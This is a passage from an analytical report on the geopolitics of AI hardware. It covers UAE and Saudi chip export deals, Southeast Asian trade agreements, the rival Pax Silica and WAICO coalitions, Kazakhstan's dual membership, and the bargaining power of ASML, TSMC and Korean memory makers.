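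Headlines described a promotion to the same export group as India, South Korea and European states. For AI chips the change was narrower. BIS does not currently enforce its worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips against most countries in that group, so moving the UAE there would have ended the requirement for nearly everyone in the country. BIS prevented this by writing the UAE back into the rule by name. Only buyers on an approved list can now get chips without a licence:

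- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.

Buyers not on the list must still apply, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. An Emirati bank or university that wants its own cluster can ask to join the list. The US commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and a White House adviser.

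If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by the date set for G42, they must apply again to stay on the list. Bloomberg has since reported exploratory talks about selling a majority of G42 to American companies or setting up a new vehicle in the United States, according to The Next Web. G42 declined to comment, and nobody has announced a decision. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes, but these were not enough for G42 to count as American.

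The rule also revived a dispute over Sheikh Tahnoon's business with the Trump family. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, one of the sheikh's funds agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the family's cryptocurrency company. Democrats in Congress said the chip decision looked like an illegal favour in return for payment. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Kessler of BIS said the discussions had not touched on the family or the company. No investigation has found wrongdoing. The link still matters to other buyers because, if personal ties did help, a government without them could make the same concessions as G42 and get less in return.

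Saudi Arabia has not gone as far along this route as the UAE, which is the only country the July rule covers. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, got approval for 35,000 GB300s on the same day as G42 and under the same general conditions, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) treats both approvals as parts of one policy of "Compute Diplomacy".

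### Malaysia, Indonesia and the tariff deals

Southeast Asian governments have made a different kind of concession. Washington asked them to support its economic-security policy in return for lower tariffs. Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States on 26 October 2025, and Indonesia signed one on 19 February 2026. Each accepted a general US tariff of 19 per cent, below the rates Trump had threatened.

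The most disputed clause in Malaysia's agreement is Article 5.1. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on grounds of economic or national security and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia is to adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. China is the obvious target, though the article doesn't name it. Under other provisions, Malaysia is to cooperate on export controls, and the United States can end the agreement and restore the higher tariff if Malaysia signs a new trade deal with a country that threatens essential American interests. Indonesia accepted similar commitments.

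Malaysian critics said their government had handed part of its trade policy to Washington. Ministers replied that the clause applies only to a "shared" concern, so Malaysia can decide that it doesn't share one. The wording allows that reading, but Malaysia could still lose its tariff rate if it refuses, so its freedom to say no depends largely on how much Washington cares about the particular case.

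These clauses have been legally weak from the start. After signing, both governments still had to complete their domestic procedures and notify each other before the Malaysian agreement could enter into force. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the reciprocal tariffs did not authorise tariffs. Malaysia and Indonesia had accepted the clauses largely to escape those tariffs. They still had some reason not to provoke the US administration, because it could turn to other tariff laws.

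Malaysia's controls on AI chips don't depend on the agreement. Since 14 July 2025, anyone moving American high-performance AI chips out of or through Malaysia has needed a permit under its Strategic Trade Act of 2010. Washington had been worried that smugglers were using Malaysia to get Nvidia chips to China. The permit addresses smuggling at the border, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips inside a Malaysian data centre. G42's monitoring is meant to cover how chips are used as well as where they are, which makes it a much larger concession than Malaysia's permit.

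Neither country treated the American agreements as a promise to stay out of Chinese institutions. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that both signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, on 16 July 2026. The American agreements' clauses cover imports, export controls and trade deals, so they don't plainly forbid joining WAICO. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are not on SESEC's list of members.

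Malaysia and Indonesia therefore come closer to hedging than the UAE does, although they have so far given up little by joining WAICO. Malaysia was more cautious about Chinese hardware. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced an AI project running on Huawei's Ascend chips, days after BIS had warned that using those chips could breach American export rules. The government withdrew the announcement the next day and later described the project as private.

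### Packages from Washington and Beijing

The Gulf agreements took years of separate negotiation. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order on 23 July 2025, is meant to make such sales more routine. Groups of companies propose a complete package of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming, and name the countries they want to sell to. The Commerce Department chooses among the proposals. The winners get priority for government loans, guarantees and diplomatic help, but must still comply with export controls.

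A complete package suits a country that has money or credit but few engineers, because the parts already work together. It also puts every layer under the jurisdiction of one foreign government and makes any layer expensive to replace later. The order's stated purpose was to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries, so excluding Chinese technology is part of its aim.

Leicht's *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* describes a strategy in which a great power attaches conditions to AI exports to bind partners and shut its rival out of their markets. He contrasts this with a purely commercial strategy of selling as much as possible. American policy includes both. In 2025 he thought China was too far behind in computing and models to impose restrictive terms of its own, and China's recent offers fit that view.

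Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that China would fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years, along with training programmes, seminars and cooperation centres for developing countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. WAICO is also supposed to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers. SESEC, which advises European bodies on Chinese standards, compares this to China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

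China's offer requires less of buyers at the outset than the American one and would help a ministry with few trained staff. But Xi's pledge doesn't include chips or data-centre capacity on the scale of the American licences, so it wouldn't replace what the UAE is buying.

### Capacity at home, control abroad

The UAE's bargain has arguably worked. The country had trouble getting advanced chips in 2023, and three years later its government agencies can import them under a licence exemption with no expiry date. Washington can block future shipments, but it would struggle to take back chips already running in Abu Dhabi. The UAE also has money that American developers want. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements there on energy, investment and public services, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in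 *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

On the other reading, the UAE is mainly a landlord. American companies will use most of the campus's computing power, American rules will determine who their customers are, and the leading Emirati AI company must keep asking to stay on a list. In June 2026, an Emirati user would have lost access to Fable 5 even if the model had been running in Abu Dhabi.

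The second reading fits most of the campus better, and the first fits the government's own share. The UAE's influence is harder to judge. Its terms improved after it spent money and gave military help, and Sheikh Tahnoon could take his case directly to the White House. But an investor in OpenAI gets no vote on export licences, and a later administration may value the same favours less. Leicht argues that if the great powers restrict access to AI, smaller states will need to be both trustworthy and indispensable. G42 has done a great deal to show that it can be trusted, but it is less clearly indispensable to Washington, since American companies could put the data centres elsewhere, though more slowly and perhaps at greater cost.

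Selling G42 to American owners would remove the need for renewals but give up much of the national control that usually justifies building AI at home. The UAE would still bear the local costs. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the finished campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

The Stargate campus would also remain a military target. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces named Stargate in a video that showed its position next to an air base used by American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that Emirati planners are now replacing the single campus with smaller sites around the country, some possibly underground. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan, or how much cost and delay it would add.

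## Rival coalitions and the pressure to choose one

The UAE negotiated its chip deals directly with Washington. It also belongs to Pax Silica, the coalition the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. China has a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries founded it in July 2026. Neither founding text bars members from joining the other group. But in August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling its partners to choose between the two.

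### A declaration and a treaty

*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, is about 500 words long. Most of its paragraphs open with phrases such as "we believe" or "we encourage". Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information calls the declaration non-binding in *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration does not name China, but its passages on dumping, overcapacity and "excessive dependencies" match common American complaints about Chinese trade.

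WAICO is based on a signed agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. The agreement's main provisions, which SESEC has summarised, go further than the Declaration in setting up institutions but require little more of members.

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
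|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Secure supply chains at every layer, from minerals to frontier models | Cooperation on AI and its governance, and a smaller gap between rich and poor countries |
| Organs | None in the Declaration | A Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out |
| What members undertake | To cooperate on investment security, unfair trade practices and the protection of sensitive technology | To work together on training and research, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN |
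| Money | No contributions | No budget or dues in SESEC's summary |
| AI safety | "Trustworthy systems" are essential to security | Reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI" |
| Source | Australia's Department of Industry | SESEC |

The legal difference has mattered little so far, because WAICO was still mostly a signed plan in its first four months. A treaty usually binds a state only after the state ratifies it, and WAICO's members had barely begun to do this by November. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China had been the first to ratify and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency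 Xinhua.

Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor WAICO's agreement does much for AI safety. The Declaration uses "trusted" mostly to describe suppliers and partners, so the term is about who made a system and who controls it. WAICO's agreement includes safe AI among its aims, but none of the organisation's three work priorities is about safety. The Declaration has no provisions for testing models, reporting incidents or limiting dangerous capabilities, and SESEC lists none for WAICO. Joining either group would not give a government a say in how developers test frontier models.

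### Who has joined

Pax Silica began with seven signatories. India signed on 20 February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and added a bilateral statement with the United States, according to Gulf Today (2026). The largest group joined at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten newcomers and gives a total of 24 signatories. The remaining six appear in the membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

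WAICO grew faster. According to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), eight more countries signed within about two weeks of the Shanghai ceremony, bringing the total to 37.

| Coalition | Joined | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Australia's Department of Industry |
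| Pax Silica | Between the two summits | Finland, India, Norway, Philippines, Qatar, Sweden, United Arab Emirates | The National; Gulf Today |
| Pax Silica | June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, **Kazakhstan**, Netherlands, Panama | Tanner and colleagues |
| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | Algeria, Belarus, Brazil, Cambodia, Cameroon, China, Congo (Brazzaville), Cuba, Ethiopia, Indonesia, **Kazakhstan**, Kenya, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Lesotho, Malaysia, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela, Zambia | SESEC |
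| WAICO | 30–31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Vietnam | Fudan University |

Each coalition has since gained at least one member that is missing from the table. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, and Guo spoke of 38 WAICO founders in November, but neither named the new member. The Lithuanian government has posted a copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* on an official website, which suggests interest but does not prove that Lithuania has signed. Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement and is not in the count of 24.

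Kazakhstan is the only state in both Pax Silica and WAICO. Even Southeast Asia, the region on which scholars based much of the theory of hedging, has split between the two coalitions. Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica, seven of their neighbours are in WAICO, and Thailand is in neither. The Asan Forum's four clear hedgers (Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore) have each joined only one coalition. This doesn't mean they have taken sides, because membership is only one of a country's ties and probably not the most important. Malaysia and Indonesia, for instance, are in WAICO but also have trade agreements with Washington.

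The two groups also recruit differently. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, which appeared before the June summit, describes a membership chosen mainly for what each country can supply. Japan and South Korea make semiconductors, Australia has minerals, and the UAE and Qatar have energy and capital. The Netherlands, home of ASML, was then still refusing American requests to sign, but it had agreed by June. WAICO accepts any state. A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that its first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, though China accounts for a large share of both. Most members have little AI industry.

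Ten of WAICO's 29 founders are African, and three more African states joined at the end of July. Unnamed participants in a discussion that month, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, were therefore wrong to describe the organisation as having "few African participants". Their claim that it had "no Western" participants was more accurate, since no G7 country has joined. Serbia and Georgia are the closest it has to Western members.

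### What the European Union signed up to

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June. It presented the signing as part of its policy of technological sovereignty and said that international cooperation would make European technology more competitive (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). That position is reasonable given how heavily the EU depends on American companies.

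The timing was awkward, however, because the June cut-off was still in force. The Declaration's signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across every layer of AI technology, which would include frontier models. Yet the "trusted partners" that regained access to Mythos 5 the next day were all American. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance in technology and protecting critical technologies were "not mutually exclusive" and that Pax Silica was built on that understanding.

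Other signatories noticed, and participants in the July discussion reported that many wanted reassurance about future access to American frontier models. Signatories can cite the Declaration when they seek that reassurance, but they have no way to enforce it. During the cut-off, countries in Pax Silica had no better access than countries outside it.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 governments, including the United States, signed a second document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the "AI Opportunity Statement". It is available on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Reports often confuse it with the Pax Silica Declaration, partly because Washington presented both under the Pax Silica name. Going by ITIF's August count, at least ten of the 35 have not signed the Declaration. The statement's signatories share a "desire"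 to promote entrepreneurship, invest in data centres and energy, and support both open and closed models. They may also export AI technology together.

Signatories of the Statement support "pro-innovation" rules for "secure and trusted" AI. A government could argue that a strict safety law meets this description, because people are more willing to buy systems they trust. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the Statement in stronger terms, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg, the State Department official in charge of Pax Silica, leaned towards MLex's reading when he told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Asked about danger, he spoke of cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure.

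The Statement imposes no duties and gives governments little reason to refuse it, which probably explains why more of them joined it than the Declaration. In August, its signatories learned from the press that Washington might attach a condition to it after all.

### The draft letter and the October warning

On 14 August Reuters reported on an undated State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter as saying, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The State Department described signing as a "commitment" and more than a "membership subscription", and urged governments to choose deliberately, but did not name China. *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), which carried the Reuters story, described the penalty for also joining China's coalition as exclusion from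 the American one.

Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change. The department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". Nobody has publicly confirmed that the letter was sent, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted in August, not of a rule that partners must follow.

The department took much the same position publicly in October. In a statement to the Associated Press, it ruled out trusting any Pax Silica member that was "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI (ABC News, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, 2026). A government that signed WAICO's agreement but never ratified it, or sent only a junior diplomat to its meetings, could say that it was not engaging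 "substantively". Washington has not said who would judge this or what would happen to a member judged to be doing so.

Because the warning was publicized, a government considering WAICO in September knew that joining might annoy Washington, whether or not its foreign ministry had received a letter. It is hard to tell whether the warning deterred anyone. Eight countries joined WAICO in the last two days of July, but only one more had joined by early November. The warning may have put others off, or the governments that wanted to be founders may have signed early.

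### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November ten Pax Silica members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a "Founders Retreat" that Helberg convened. The signatories were the original seven members plus India, Qatar and the UAE. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat the protection of critical supply chains as a shared endeavour.

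Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the ten governments proposed working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The coalition's founding text sets up no regular bodies, so these would be its first. How the groups will work and who will pay for them is still undecided.

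The text also creates a smaller group inside Pax Silica. Fourteen of the 24 members the coalition had in June did not sign, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. The event was for founders and other early members, so their absence does not suggest punishment. But if the working groups start handling sensitive matters such as smuggled chips, Washington could keep a partner it doubts out of them without expelling it. That would be easier than enforcing the draft letter, and it would suit members that do not want a public quarrel with China.

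### Trust and openness

Washington's case for exclusivity starts from the danger of depending on a rival. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that opponents were using supply chains for political coercion and that "dependency is being used as a leash". New India Abroad reported that he told a congressional committee the question was who would control AI's industrial foundations and who would have to depend on them. On this view, Pax Silica exists to build sources of minerals, chips and energy that Beijing cannot shut off. A member with close ties to China could undermine this by passing technology to China or by withholding minerals at Beijing's request.

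China's restrictions on rare earths support the first part of this argument. It is less clear that WAICO membership adds to the danger. SESEC's account of the agreement includes no requirement that members share another country's technology or restrict exports to anyone, and China could put pressure on a government whether or not it had joined. The United States can already use export licences to control where its chips go. WAICO's plan to match countries with AI suppliers is a better reason for concern, because Chinese companies could use it to win customers, but that concern is about market share. Helberg has been open about this too, telling the Hudson Institute audience that American-led systems should be "the global default".

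The argument about leashes also applies to the United States. A country that drops its Chinese ties to stay in Pax Silica becomes more dependent on American suppliers, and in June those suppliers had to cut off its users at a few hours' notice. The Atlantic Council thought the coalition appealed to partners because it offered them an economic order of their own and went beyond "Don't do business with Beijing". It warned that Pax Silica's approach to China would affect some allies' willingness to take part. The draft letter moved towards the position the Atlantic Council had hoped the coalition would avoid.

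Beijing presents WAICO as open to everyone. Guo said in November that China would welcome more members and focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the Associated Press that "AI should not be owned by major countries" and that the United States and China should stop guarding against each other. WAICO has so far been consistent with this message. It admitted Kazakhstan after the country had joined Pax Silica, and its Council can grant observer status to states that don't want full membership.

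Openness also suits China's position. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution notes that Washington already has a strong network of allies, while Beijing has to court other countries to build an alternative. China therefore has good reason not to make demands of countries when they join, though it could become more demanding later. Members could plausibly adopt Chinese-led standards, since WAICO is based in Shanghai and most of them have limited technical capacity. But WAICO has barely started work, so there is no evidence yet either way. China's conduct outside WAICO is not especially open. Its licensing rules of October 2025, now on hold, would apply to foreign manufacturers in WAICO member states as well as in the West.

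### Money and projects

Both coalitions have announced more than they have delivered. On 26 March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductors. Bureaucracy Times searched public records but could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Private and state investors are supposed to add to the fund. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* mentions Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the UAE's Mubadala, but describes their investment as proposed.

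The most concrete project is Pax Pass, a system for tracking shipments of chips, data-centre equipment and minerals through Panama. It would combine customs declarations and cargo records, use AI to assess the risk of each shipment, and speed verified cargo through. This could help exporters and make smuggling easier to detect. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for it, and applications closed on 20 August. By 17 November Bureaucracy Times had found no record of a winner, though it cautioned that its search might have missed one. Tanner and colleagues write that the money comes from the Pax Silica Fund, while Bureaucracy Times treats it as separate, so the $250 million and the $50 million may overlap.

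Pax Pass also fits poorly with the demand for exclusivity. Bean says a second phase could extend it to several other economies, including Indonesia, a founding member of WAICO that has not joined Pax Silica. A shipping network is much less useful if it leaves out large trading countries, so American officials have a practical reason to work with some states that the draft letter would keep at a distance.

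Elsewhere Bean found a training initiative with Stanford University and plans for a 40,000-acre industrial park in the Philippines, where agreements with companies still needed to be finalised. He supports the coalition but saw "few tangible outcomes" in August. Members are supposed to get "concierge" help with buying American AI. The Atlantic Council noted that foreign companies appeared unable to join the groups bidding under the American AI Exports Program, which would limit what a partner country's own firms could gain.

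WAICO has produced even less. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Chinese outlet Caixin, describes Xi Jinping's July pledge as 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. Other coverage, including the MIT Sloan report, described it as 5,000 research projects, which would cost far more. The pledge was probably for training places, since WAICO's first priority is to build skills. Some participants in the July discussion called WAICO an "optics exercise" and thought China had helped developing countries more by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download without joining an organisation.

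### Kazakhstan in both coalitions

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, travelled to Washington in June to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai. According to the Associated Press, Pax Silica membership promised technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in AI supply chains, while WAICO membership promised a voice in setting AI standards. Reuters reported that the double membership alarmed Washington, and Stanciuc identifies it as the event that led to the draft letter.

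Kazakhstan has about 21 million people, large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need, and cheap electricity for data centres. Earlier in 2026 its government signed an investment deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data center valley". Kazakh officials also reported a record $2.8 billion in direct investment from China in 2025, and Xi met President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in July to discuss more. These figures are not enough to tell which partner matters more, because the first is the maximum value of one future project and the second is a single year's investment across the whole economy.

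The former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press that "everyone is hedging" and that Kazakhstan was in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan's conduct is a clearer case of hedging than a mixture of American and Chinese software would be, because it has kept formal ties to both powers and irritated one of them by doing so. It is unclear whether Kazakhstan expected that irritation, since the draft letter came only after it had signed both texts.

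Kazakhstan has faced no public penalty so far. In late October, more than two months after the Reuters story, the Associated Press still described it as a member of both groups. Nobody has reported that it offered to leave WAICO or that Nvidia's project has stalled.

Kazakhstan would lose little if it were expelled from Pax Silica now, since the fund has no confirmed spending and Pax Pass has not started. The data centre is a more serious risk because it depends on American chips, and Washington could refuse or delay their export licences whether or not Kazakhstan stayed in the coalition.

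Pushing Kazakhstan out of Pax Silica would also hurt the United States. The Atlantic Council argued that the coalition's members depended on outsiders for minerals, and that Australia and India could not fill the gap alone. Kazakhstan helps to fill it. Without Kazakhstan in the coalition, China would become a more important customer for minerals that the coalition was created to secure, which may be why Washington has so far only issued warnings. A country without such a resource would have less reason to expect the same patience.

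## Bargaining power from a place in the supply chain

Kazakhstan's minerals may have made Washington more patient with it. Other smaller states make things that the American AI industry would find much harder to do without, such as Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese processors and Korean memory. Of these three states, the Netherlands has perhaps the best position, but its dealings with Washington since 2022 suggest that their governments mostly cannot bargain hard.

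### When a supplier has leverage

Leverage here means the ability to change or limit what a great power decides. A state can get it from a position in the supply chain if the great power has few substitutes for what the state supplies and would need years to develop another. The state also needs the legal power to stop the supply, and stopping it must hurt the great power more than it hurts the state. Dylan adds in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that the state has to withstand retaliation for as long as the dispute lasts, including in other fields such as finance or defence.

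Some positions in the supply chain have few substitutes because of high fixed costs and economies of scale, according to *Unpacking the AI supply chain*. A newcomer has to cover the fixed costs before it sells anything, while an established firm spreads them over many customers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, contrasts AI with oil. A country can buy oil from many producers, but several layers of AI have only one or two suppliers and no near-term replacement.

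These conditions can easily give a company a strong position without giving its government one. ASML can charge high prices because nobody else sells its best machines. The Dutch government gains leverage only if it can credibly order ASML to stop selling them.

### ASML and its American parts

ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* describes ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines as the only scalable way to mass-produce the chips that today's AI needs. ASML also dominates the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, where its only competitor is Japan's Nikon. DUV machines use light with a longer wavelength and can make chips down to the generation the industry calls 7 nanometres. EUV machines make chips from the 5-nanometre generation onwards.

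A rival would need a very long time to catch up. EUV cost an estimated tens of billions of dollars to develop. The light comes from a unit with more than 450,000 components, in which a laser heats droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius tens of thousands of times a second. ASML's engineers also work alongside customers' machines and have skills that people can learn only on the job. Canon has worked for years on a method that stamps circuits onto silicon, but the stamps wear out.

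The weakness is that ASML's EUV machines depend on American technology, which brings them within reach of US export rules, including the foreign direct product rule. ASML makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, which paid for some of the early research. Its subsidiary Cymer makes the light sources in San Diego, and other American sites supply research and inspection tools. The machines also contain chips that American companies designed with American software. Germany has leverage over ASML too, because Zeiss is the only maker of the mirrors and Trumpf supplies the lasers.

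Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their governments' negotiations over sales of immersion DUV machines to China. The two governments took these steps:

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment, then presses allies to do the same |
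| January 2023 | Both | Reach an unpublished deal to limit sales of immersion DUV machines to China |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the most precise of these machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires licences for less precise Dutch machines with any American content, if they are going to advanced chip plants |
| January 2024 | Netherlands | Revokes licences it had given ASML for two advanced models |
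| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the less precise machines, which ends the American requirement |
| December 2024 | United States | Applies the foreign direct product rule to re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

Some of this looks like Dutch leverage. The United States restricted its own companies first, and US official Alan Estevez called that a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would bear some of the cost. The Dutch then took five months to issue their first rules and let ASML keep shipping under licence for months after that. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023.

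Dylan concludes that Dutch leverage was mostly an illusion. The United States would not have restricted its own firms unless it expected the controls to slow Chinese chipmaking, and the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When American officials noticed how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch revoked the licences. The Netherlands recovered the formal right to license its own exports with its September 2024 rule, which adopted the restriction Washington had already imposed.

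The former American officials said they could easily have used the foreign direct product rule from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances, and partly because they feared allied companies would redesign their products to avoid American components. None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Former officials have some reason to remember their restraint as generosity, and this was a single negotiation. It also tested only whether the Dutch could resist an American demand, not whether they could bargain for something like access to AI models. Still, if the threat of losing ASML's machines had worried Washington, an interviewee would probably have said so. A Dutch embargo would also have hurt ASML first, since the company depends on American parts and its best customers make chips for American designers.

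The Dutch did gain time, which was worth a lot to ASML. In 2024, even with the first controls in force, 70 per cent of its immersion DUV sales still came from China.

### The MATCH Act

A bill in the US Congress threatens that business. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States would restrict their equipment on its own. The bill covers immersion DUV machines and support for those already in China, so Chinese factories could lose the engineers who keep the machines running.

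NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington in June 2026 to discuss the bill, the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short time. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica the same week. If it hoped that joining would earn enough goodwill to stop the bill, that had not happened by November.

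The Dutch government then formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risks to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). It also told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might have to stop doing business in China altogether, according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

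Sjoerdsma was working with the European Commission, Germany and France to keep the bill from passing, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg. If it passes, he plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures. Seeking European support makes sense given what happened in 2023. The Netherlands could not sustain a long trade fight with the United States alone, but the EU has a much larger market and could last longer. It will be difficult to persuade other members to accept losses for the sake of a Dutch company's sales to China.

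### TSMC's factories

TSMC may be as hard to replace as ASML. Nvidia has no factories of its own, so a long stoppage in Taiwan would quickly hold up American AI.

The Taiwanese government would find this bargaining power very hard to use. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons and for support against China, so a chip embargo would endanger its defence. Washington has also shown that it can decide who TSMC sells to, as an American rule led the company to drop Huawei in 2020. TSMC is more useful to Taiwan as a reason for other countries to care about the island's safety.

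But the danger of a conflict with China also gives TSMC's customers a reason to want factories elsewhere, and Washington has pushed for them. In March 2025, with President Trump threatening tariffs on imported chips, TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion. The company may do well, because it gets factories close to its largest customers and some protection from tariffs. Taiwan's government does less well, because every advanced chip that TSMC can make in Arizona slightly reduces the harm to the United States of losing the factories in Taiwan. The change will be slow, since new plants take years to build and still need Taiwanese engineers and suppliers.

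Washington can maintain pressure through Section 232, a trade law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. Brookings notes that the law covers semiconductors and the equipment for making them, so Washington could use it against Dutch and Korean exports as well as Taiwanese ones.

### Korean memory

SK Hynix and Samsung make South Korea's high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor spends much of its time moving data and would sit idle without this memory. Korea's position is weaker than the Dutch or Taiwanese ones in one respect, because the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. Micron could not quickly replace Korean supplies if they stopped, but Washington would have a domestic producer to expand.

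Legal control over the memory is again divided, because the American rules of December 2024 restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory made in Korea. The Korean firms would also lose their most valuable customers in any embargo on the United States, which is Korea's military ally.

In 2019 Japan restricted exports of several chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers, as Liu (2026) recounts in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Japan had real leverage, but using it gave South Korea a reason to pay for substitutes. A buyer might tolerate dependence on one supplier for decades if the supplier never threatens to cut off supply.

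### Minerals, electricity and land

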